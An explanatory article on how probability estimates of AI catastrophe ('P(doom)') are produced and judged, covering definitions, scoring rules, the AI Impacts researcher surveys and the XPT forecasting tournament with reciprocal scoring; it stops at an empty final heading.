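# Small probability estimates for AI catastrophe: how they are made and how reliable they are

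## What does a one percent chance of AI catastrophe mean?

An estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe, informally called "P(doom)" (short for "probability of doom"), is the probability someone assigns to artificial intelligence killing a large share of humanity. These estimates are often 1% or less. AI researchers, forecasters, philosophers and company heads have published them, and research groups now collect them from AI models as well. No such catastrophe has happened, so the probability can't be calculated from past records, and each estimate is a judgement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives a range from effectively zero (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

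That spread comes partly from real disagreement about AI and partly from people answering different questions. A figure such as 1% means little unless its author specifies the event, the deadline and any conditions, and the reader knows whose judgement it is.

### Event, date, condition, judge

Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Forecasting researchers have had to define their terms more strictly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which used two thresholds that Hadshar gives in a summary written with the institute. An AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and AI extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The Black Death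 and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of the world's population, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, but they took decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would meet even the catastrophe threshold.

Other people use similar words for far smaller events. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, sets its threshold for "catastrophic risk" at a few dozen casualties. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of a 2026 study that polled 272 experts, sets its own at a million deaths. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a report on one wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring expert survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), includes questions about a modest "harm event" as well as the full catastrophe.

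| Term | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (California Legislature) | More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or damage exceeds $1 billion |
| Major AI harm event (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 50 people die, or damage reaches $100 billion |
| Catastrophic outcome (*Prioritizing risks from AI*) | More than 1 million people die, or financial loss exceeds $100 billion |
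| AI catastrophe (XPT and LEAP) | More than 10% of the people alive die within five years |
| AI extinction (XPT) | Fewer than 5,000 people remain |
| Existential catastrophe | Humanity dies out, or permanently loses most of its prospects |

Unless a source defines it otherwise, "AI catastrophe" means the 10% event. Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction, but it only partly overlaps with the 10% event. A disaster that killed 15% of humanity, after which the survivors rebuilt, would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. If AI systems took permanent control of the world without killing anybody, that would be an existential catastrophe but not a 10% event. Survey questions are often about existential catastrophe. For example, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent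 and severe disempowerment of the human species".

The choice of event can affect the estimate more than any other factor. In the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance of the smaller harm event by 2050, while the expert figure for an AI catastrophe by that year was 2%.

Dates slip more easily than definitions do. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". That runs to 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the sentence correctly and then restated it as a chance of destruction "by 2030", and the headline of The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) has the same date. Keeping the 10% while cutting the period to four years or so more than doubles the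 yearly risk, and Hubinger had said no such thing. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls the remedy of the psychologist Philip Tetlock for vague experts: tie the forecast to something objective, set a deadline, and wait. (Waiting, as Harford adds, is not wholly satisfactory when the forecast is the death of everyone.)

A sceptic's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe can rise when the estimate covers a longer period. The XPT's superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years.

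Then there is the condition. An unconditional figure covers every way the future might go, while a conditional one assumes that something has happened, for example that somebody has built advanced AI. If A stands for advanced AI and C for catastrophe, the two connect like this:

P(C) = P(C given A) × P(A) + P(C given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of advanced AI by some date and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, and thinks catastrophe is impossible without it. The unconditional chance of catastrophe is then 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, and someone could accurately quote the forecaster as saying either 5% or 1%. LEAP's median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or beating the best humans at mental and physical work. The unconditional figure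 was 5%, so reporting the 10% without its condition would double the panel's estimate.

Even with all of that settled, the estimate depends on who gives it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who disagreed about AI and tried to work out why. Asked about an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group, all of them domain experts (participants chosen for knowledge of the subject), gave 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, the median answer to one question was 5%. The organisers of a Harvard event put a nearly identical question to their audience before the event began, and the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). These people had chosen to attend an event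 about AI risk, so their median is not a reliable guide to the public's.

### Belief and frequency

Probabilities in daily life often rest on counting. An insurer who says that 1% of houses in a district flood each year has records of how many did. A few of the risks in the XPT can be estimated in nearly the same way. Astral Codex Ten uses centuries of records to estimate a base rate of about 25% per century for natural plagues, and the tournament's experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar forecasts on that question, at 8% and 4% by 2100.

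There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so the number has to be a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* explains the idea with a coin that somebody has flipped and covered with a hand. The coin has already landed, so "50%" describes the ignorance of the person looking at the hand. Someone who gives that number is committed to accepting a bet on heads at even stakes. Likewise, someone who estimates "1% by 2100" would think it fair to risk $1 to win $99 if a catastrophe happens by then.

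The betting test works badly here, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* concedes that a bet cannot reveal anyone's probability for an event that nobody can verify. A bet on extinction has a related problem, because the winner would not be alive to collect. People's estimates must still be arithmetically consistent (the chance by 2050 cannot exceed the chance by 2100), but no market or record of gains and losses forces people to correct them.

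The formula usually proposed as an alternative to guessing is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has occurred s times in n trials, the rule puts its chance in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) mentions that a naive application to human extinction gives at most around 1% for a century. For example, after 98 centuries without extinction, the rule gives 1/100. Counting the roughly 3,000 centuries for which *Homo sapiens* has existed lowers the estimate to about 0.03%, while counting only centuries that contained advanced AI, of which there have been none, raises it to 1/2. Using the rule therefore still requires a judgement about which past cases resemble the future one.

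### Percent, odds and yearly risk

Small probabilities can be written in several ways, including as odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not.

| Percent | One in N | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 999,999 |

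Below about 1%, odds and probability are nearly the same number, and most of the confusion comes from the zeros. The XPT superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI was one in a million by 2030 (the last row of the table) and 0.38%, or about one in 260, by 2100. The second estimate is about 3,800 times the first, though the two look close on the page. Converting probabilities into expected lives also helps. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation, to explain why even a small contribution to safety might be worth making.

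A long-range figure can be converted into a yearly one by assuming that the risk is the same every year. For example, a 1% chance of catastrophe between the end of 2026 and the end of 2100 is spread over 74 years. If the yearly risk is r, the chance of getting through all 74 years without a catastrophe is (1 − r)⁷⁴, which must equal 0.99. Solving gives r = 1 − 0.99^(1/74) ≈ 0.0136%, or about one in 7,400 per year.

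Hardly anyone who worries about AI thinks the risk is the same every year, since it depends on what AI systems can do, which changes. If advanced AI arrives in the 2030s, most of the risk may fall in the years around its arrival. A world that came through those years might or might not be much safer afterwards. The arrival date is also very uncertain. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047.

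Forecasts for several dates can be used to check whether the implied yearly risk is constant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median forecasts of four leading AI models for an AI catastrophe: 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These imply a yearly rate that rises nearly thirtyfold, from 0.01% in the first year to about 0.29% from 2031 to 2050, and then halves to about 0.14%. LEAP's human experts gave 0.3%, 2% and 5% for the same three calendar dates, which implies a fairly level rate of 0.06% to 0.09% a year throughout. Individual experts may still expect the risk to vary. If one person puts the danger in the 2030s and another in the 2070s, a median can smooth both peaks away.

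### Grading a forecast

A single forecast of 1% can almost never be proved wrong, because events with a 1% chance do sometimes happen. The natural test is calibration, which means checking whether the events a person gave a 1% chance happened about once in a hundred times. But calibration alone is a weak standard. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

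Scoring rules also reward forecasters for telling one case from another. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better. Someone who says 70% for rain on a day when it rains scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually occurred:

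Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

The same rain forecast scores −ln(0.7) ≈ 0.36. Lower is again better, and a forecaster who gave 0% to an event that then happened gets an infinite penalty.

Now apply both rules to two people, one of whom said 1% for a catastrophe and the other 0.1%.

| | Forecast 1% | Forecast 0.1% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, nothing happens | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.000099 |
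| Brier, it happens | 0.9801 | 0.9980 | 0.0179 |
| Logarithmic, nothing happens | 0.0101 | 0.0010 | 0.0091 |
| Logarithmic, it happens | 4.61 | 6.91 | 2.30 |

If no catastrophe happens, the Brier score barely distinguishes two forecasters whose estimates differ by a factor of ten. Their scores differ by about a thousandth of the rain forecaster's penalty for one fairly good forecast. Even if the catastrophe happened, their Brier scores would be almost equally bad. Under the logarithmic score, the lower forecast would receive a much larger penalty, by 2.30 for the factor of ten, but only if the catastrophe happened and someone survived to calculate it.

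The Brier score gives forecasters little incentive to think hard about small probabilities. A forecaster who believes q and reports p should expect a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where lower is better. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, so reporting q always gives the best expected score. But the penalty for believing 1% and reporting 0.1% is only 0.000081. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about the XPT, where experts gave AI extinction by 2100 a 3% chance and superforecasters about 0.4%: if humanity is still here in 2100, that will be very little evidence for either side. A person who began with even odds on which group had the better number would end at about 51 to 49 in favour of the superforecasters. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who have worked on forecasting tournaments themselves, list "slow accuracy feedback"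 among the reasons tournaments suit this subject badly.

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe come from surveys, forecasting tournaments and standing panels, and models. Survey organizers question a large group, usually AI researchers, and report the median or average answer. Organizers of tournaments and panels select participants and ask them for reasons as well as numbers, sometimes offering prizes for accuracy or persuasion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tournament, the XPT. Modelers break the route to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiply these probabilities together.

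## How do surveys of AI researchers produce their figures?

In January 2024, headlines reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity (Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). The figure came from AI Impacts, a research group that polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey, by Grace and colleagues, is the largest with published results. The 5% is its median answer to a question that covered more than extinction; the mean was 16.2%.

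### From 21,800 names to 2,778 answers

Grace and colleagues began with everyone who had published in 2022 at five large AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. This gave them about 21,800 names and 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 failed. Among the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to take part. The organisers also offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The response rate was substantially higher in the paid group, so they then offered $50 to everybody.

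The survey had too many questions for one sitting, so the software chose at random which ones each person saw, and most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Nearly everyone got two questions about very bad outcomes. The first told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second, near the end, was one of three differently worded questions about extinction. Each respondent's version was picked at random, so the three groups should hold similar views, and any large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording.

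### The wordings and their answers

All three extinction questions begin "What probability do you put on" and include the phrase "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the stated cause and in whether there is a deadline. The table gives the 2023 results, with the five-outcome question in the last row.

| What varied | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
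|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", but "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "extremely bad" outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The median in the second row is twice the median in the first, though it should be no higher. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction (somebody could also use AI to engineer a virus), so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 5% and 10%. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the disaster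 easier to imagine.

Adding a 100-year deadline left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Either respondents expect nearly all of the danger to fall within a century, or they gave little thought to the deadline.

The last row is also odd because its mean is the lowest of the four, although largely the same people answered. "Extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, and respondents were told to assume that very powerful machines exist, which should raise the estimate. The likely reason is the format. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so they could raise the probability of disaster only by lowering that of another outcome, whereas a question about extinction alone doesn't remind them of the alternatives.

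None of the four measures extinction alone. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for extinction and how much is for outcomes in which people survive without power. Grace adds that there is some evidence that the share for extinction is low, because some respondents wrote in about other outcomes. So the 5% is closer to an estimate of existential catastrophe than of everybody dying, contrary to the headlines.

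### Why the mean is three times the median

If ten researchers answered the first extinction question with 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.4%, almost exactly the real results. The two highest answers would account for nearly three quarters of that mean. If both were 20% instead, the mean would fall to 8.4% and the median would stay at 5%.

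Grace and colleagues report an interquartile range (the distance between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranked list) of 19 points for this question. Since the median is 5%, the quartiles are probably 1% and 20%. That would mean a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 20% or more. Neither the median of 5% nor the mean of 16% is a good summary of answers this varied. Choosing which of the two to report is a separate problem, and the choice has a large effect on small probabilities.

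People also seem to answer in round numbers. The interquartile ranges for the other two wordings of the question are 29 points, which suggests quartiles of 1% and 30%, and 19.9 points, which suggests 0.1% and 20%. In a check on people who dropped out, AI Impacts found that the median would still be 5% even if it were really the answer now at the 45th percentile. Everyone between the 45th and 50th percentiles therefore answered 5%, so at least one respondent in twenty gave exactly that figure.

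When many respondents give the same answer and the median falls on it, the median hardly changes even if opinions shift. The median probability for the "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

Rounding distorts the smallest estimates most. Grace would not be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers represented tiny fractions of a percent. The survey is therefore a poor way to distinguish a researcher who believes the probability is 0.01% from one who believes it is 0.5%, a fiftyfold difference.

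Some critics suspect that even respondents who answer 5% have a minuscule probability in mind, citing an experiment in which asking differently cut the public's estimates almost a millionfold. Grace replies that someone thinking of 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and that the many answers of 10% and 50% would be hard to explain as failed attempts to write tiny numbers. This is a good defense of the median, but it doesn't support the lowest quarter of the answers.

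### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the invited researchers did not take part. If researchers who fear AI are more likely to respond, the results overstate how worried the field is.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups a similar question with five possible outcomes, giving "existential catastrophe" as the example of an extremely bad result (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

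| Group | Invited | Response rate | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| 100 highly cited AI researchers | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 6% |

Groups that were more worried had higher response rates. Participants in the general-intelligence conferences made up a fifth of the people invited but gave more than two fifths of the 170 responses, and the overall mean estimate was 18%. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the events that the first two groups attended, so these people knew who was running the survey.

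The Harvard audience of March 2026, whose median answer fell in the 40–60% band, is a more extreme case. They had come to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The organisers had also changed the 2023 question slightly, adding an assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded and offering seven bands instead of a blank box. A second question allows a cleaner comparison because other pollsters had used the same wording. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Opinion may have shifted in those two years, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

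AI Impacts hid the topic to avoid this sort of selection, and it offers several pieces of evidence that this worked. Only 10% of respondents had given the social effects of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought, so few can have been committed activists. Of the people who answered anything, 95% reached the end, so few quit at the questions about extinction. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering, but they could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.

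The best evidence comes from people who had barely considered the subject. Among respondents who reported "a little" thought or "very little", the median for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. It was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot. (A table in the paper appears to show a far bigger split on the "extremely bad" question, with 71% of the second group giving more than 10%. Another table puts that group's median at 5%, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

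Even with enthusiasts excluded, the respondents may be unrepresentative, since some researchers may have ignored the email because they find speculation about the future of AI silly. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 589 people who hadn't responded and compared them with 369 who had. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. These differences seem to matter little for the extinction figures. Industry and academic researchers had the same median, and Grace and colleagues found that 59% of the highly cited group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. But we can't tell from citation counts and job titles what non-respondents believe about AI.

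Non-response could easily have turned a true median of 2% or 3% into 5%, but it is unlikely to have turned a true median of 0.1% into 5%. Since 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, there were about 1.4 of them for every respondent who gave less. If people in the more worried group were over 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others, the median for all the invited researchers would be below 5%. A difference of that size is quite believable, given how much response rates varied with citations. A true median of 1% would require a much larger difference. Up to three quarters of those who answered the first extinction question gave more than 1%, and they would need to have been as much as three times as likely to respond as everyone else.

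Grace and colleagues cite a separate 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others that is consistent with this. Of the 2,652 researchers invited, 524 answered, and the median probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%.

The newest published answers in the AI Impacts survey series date from October 2023. In October 2025, AI Impacts said that results from its 2024 survey were "coming soon", but none seem to have appeared.

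### A panel with much higher figures

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report higher risk estimates than the AI Impacts respondents gave. They surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in this case over three rounds. The experts anonymously rated 24 kinds of AI risk and gave their reasons. They could then read each other's responses and revise their own ratings.

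For each risk, the experts estimated the probability of different levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), over the next five years. Assuming that organisations and governments carried on as usual, the panel gave catastrophic harm a mean probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest mean was 21.5%, for "dangerous capabilities" such as skill at deception or weapons design. Competition between AI developers got 16.6%. Even assuming that people adopted pragmatic safety measures, the panel gave means above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

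At face value, the panel's estimates imply more danger in five years than the median AI researcher in 2023 saw in a hundred. The gap is probably mostly due to the panel's low threshold for catastrophic harm, which could be, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion, whereas an AI catastrophe would now have to kill over 800 million people. Experts could also count intangible harm, such as a global collapse of democracy, which explains how inequality and unemployment could be among the five risks that stayed above 10%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of harm at one level may not be equally bad.

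The figures are also means, and in the 2023 survey the mean for the first extinction question was more than three times the median. The five-level scale may have raised the figures further. An expert who had no idea what to expect and spread the probability evenly across the levels would put 20% on catastrophe, about as much as the panel gave its top risk. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

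The 24 figures also can't be combined into a total, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped somebody build a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so a single disaster might appear in the list several times. Eighteen risks of 10% each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 if they were independent.

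## How do forecasting tournaments and expert panels produce their figures?

The researchers in the AI Impacts survey answered once, on their own, and received $50 regardless of their answers. Participants in the XPT worked for five months, argued with one another, and could earn extra money for doing well. The tournament's estimates therefore reflect much more thought than the survey's. But Hadshar says it is unclear whether they are more accurate, because superforecasters built their track record mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics.

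### Five months of argument

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. (Hadshar's summary swaps these two numbers, but it also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.) About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and the tournament's expert figures for AI are the medians of their answers. With so few people, replacing a handful of them could have changed the medians noticeably.

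Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts along the way. Each team also summarised its members' reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for good reasoning. On extinction from AI, some participants argued that an AI system would have little to gain from hunting down millions of people in remote places. Others replied that it might need to succeed only once. The superforecasters and the experts were still far apart when the forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

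### Paying for answers that nobody can check

The organisers could promise to grade forecasts for 2030 or earlier against actual events. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version, in which an organiser divides skilled forecasters into two teams that cannot see each other's answers and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

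Suppose two teams of three estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Members of the first team answer 0.1%, 0.4% and 3%, and members of the second answer 0.2%, 0.5% and 6%. The organiser grades each member of the first team by the squared distance between their answer and the second team's median of 0.5%, which gives 0.16, 0.01 and 6.25. The person who answered 0.4% wins with the lowest score. The organiser can grade the answers this way without waiting until 2100.

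But the person who answered 3% may have had the best estimate. Whether the method encourages her to give it depends on what she expects the others to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea using a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If they all expect each other to aim for accuracy, the natural answer to settle on is the most accurate one.

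Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers can agree on a number without doing careful work. Karger and colleagues show this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, since anyone who deviates alone loses the prize. The low-effort answers become unstable if Anna always does the serious work, the others know that someone in the group does, and everybody believes that serious work leads to the same number. This last assumption is doubtful for AI, because after months of serious work, the XPT's AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times as high as its superforecasters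 did.

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical version. A forecaster does some research, arrives at an estimate x of the true value θ, and submits a forecast f. She cares about being close to the truth, and the organiser pays her for being close to the other forecasters' average, f̄:

Payoff = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − cost of effort

Here α measures how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she expects the truth to be and what she expects the others to say:

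f = [α × E(θ) + π × E(f̄)] / (α + π)

If everyone's research is independent and unbiased, x is her best guess for both, so she submits x. A larger prize then encourages more research without distorting the answer.

The result changes if everyone has also read the same published estimate, y. Suppose y is exactly as reliable as each forecaster's own research. An honest forecaster would average the two, giving her own research, x, a weight of 1/2. But the others have read y and have not seen x, so y is the better guide to what they will say. If everyone reasons this way, the weight on each person's own research falls to α/(2α + π). When the prize matters nine times as much as the truth, that is 1/11. If a forecaster's own research then points to 1% and the published figure is 5%, her honest answer would be 3%, but the answer that maximises her payoff is about 4.6%.

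The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that people may aim at a well-known number instead of the truth. There is little sign that XPT participants all aimed at one published figure. The estimates Hadshar collects for comparison run from 0.0005% to the philosopher Toby Ord's 10%, so there was no obvious target. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. A shared habit of giving very low numbers could still pull their forecasts away from the truth, though, if superforecasters expect it of one another.

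Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not "knave-proof". A forecaster who expects the others to be biased might shift her answer to match theirs, so they suggest recruiting people with strong records, whom nobody should expect to be biased. She might also leave out information that the other team probably lacks, but this is less of a problem with large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. One person finding it won't move the team's median unless that person tells the rest, so this safeguard also relies on open discussion. They also propose prizes for reasoning to discourage laziness and anonymous teams to prevent collusion.

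The safeguard against bias is weak for AI risk. A good record of forecasting elections and oil prices doesn't show that someone is unbiased about extinction, and a participant who thinks superforecasters underestimate AI risk has good reason to predict a low median for them.

### Testing reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people, recruited online, to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They assigned each person at random to one of three groups. In one group, the five most accurate forecasters won $100 each. In another, the $100 prizes went to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference.

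The group predicting the superforecasters' forecasts was about as accurate as the group predicting events. Their median scores were −0.52 and −0.53 on a standardised scale where lower is better, compared with −0.34 for the lottery group. The group predicting events did slightly better on a second measure, which used the whole range of values that each person considered possible.

So reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as an ordinary accuracy prize. But participants in this experiment were predicting the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, who were themselves competing for prizes for predicting real events accurately. On extinction by 2100, no one is rewarded for matching the real outcome, because everyone is predicting people who are also predicting each other. The experiment also covered less than a month and asked about everyday quantities, so it can't show whether reciprocal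 scoring helps anyone tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance.

The XPT's organisers also used the method differently, asking participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for predictions of what superforecasters and experts would say. The reciprocal score depended on the predictions, so someone who believed 10% and expected others to say 0.5% could report both numbers without lowering their score. This removes most of the temptation to copy a well-known figure. But the published long-range figures are the participants' own forecasts, and participants earned no direct reward for making those accurate. At most, the prize encouraged them to study the question and other people's reasons.

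Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of AI risk. The table compares the estimates for 2100 from the top fifth of scorers in each group with those from the whole group.

| Group | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top-scoring superforecasters (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts (about 30) | 12% | 3% |
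| Top-scoring AI experts (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events, the lower figures deserve more weight. Hadshar reports some evidence of this link for short-range questions, but too little to judge for long-range ones. High scores may also reflect shared views rather than skill. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. An expert who shared the superforecasters' views would have found them easier to predict, whoever was right about AI. The group of top-scoring AI experts also had only five members. The superforecasters' higher scores came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them already knew from years of discussing forecasts together.

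### The 2022 figures

These are the tournament's median forecasts for AI.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The relative disagreement shrinks as the period gets longer. The experts' figure for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio falls to 37 for extinction by 2050 and about eight for extinction by 2100. For catastrophe, the ratio falls from 35 to less than six.

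The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, with median estimates of 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI. They thought AI was more likely to cause extinction, at 0.38% compared with 0.074% for nuclear weapons. Dividing each extinction median by the corresponding catastrophe median is only a rough guide, but it suggests that they expected about one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes.

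The superforecasters' estimates of AI risk were low partly because they expected AI to develop slowly. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, according to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. Hadshar reports that in the same survey the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.225% overall, and at 1% assuming that AGI arrives by 2070.

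A reader can use these numbers to estimate how much a different view of AI's speed would change the overall risk. If AGI by 2070 has a 13% chance and carries a 1% risk, it contributes 0.13 × 1%, or 0.13%, to the total. The remaining 0.095% must come from the other 87% of cases, so the risk in those cases is about 0.11%. If the chance of AGI by 2070 were 80% and the risk in each case stayed the same, the overall risk would be 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 0.11%, or about 0.82%.

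Much faster progress would therefore roughly quadruple the superforecasters' estimate, but the estimate could not rise above 1% unless they also came to think AGI would be more dangerous. The AI experts who answered the same survey gave 6% on the same assumption. The two groups disagreed about what would follow AGI as well as when it would come.

The tournament is now more than four years old, and outcomes are known for 38 of its 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. None of these outcomes can show whether a forecast for 2100 is correct.

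### A panel that answers every month

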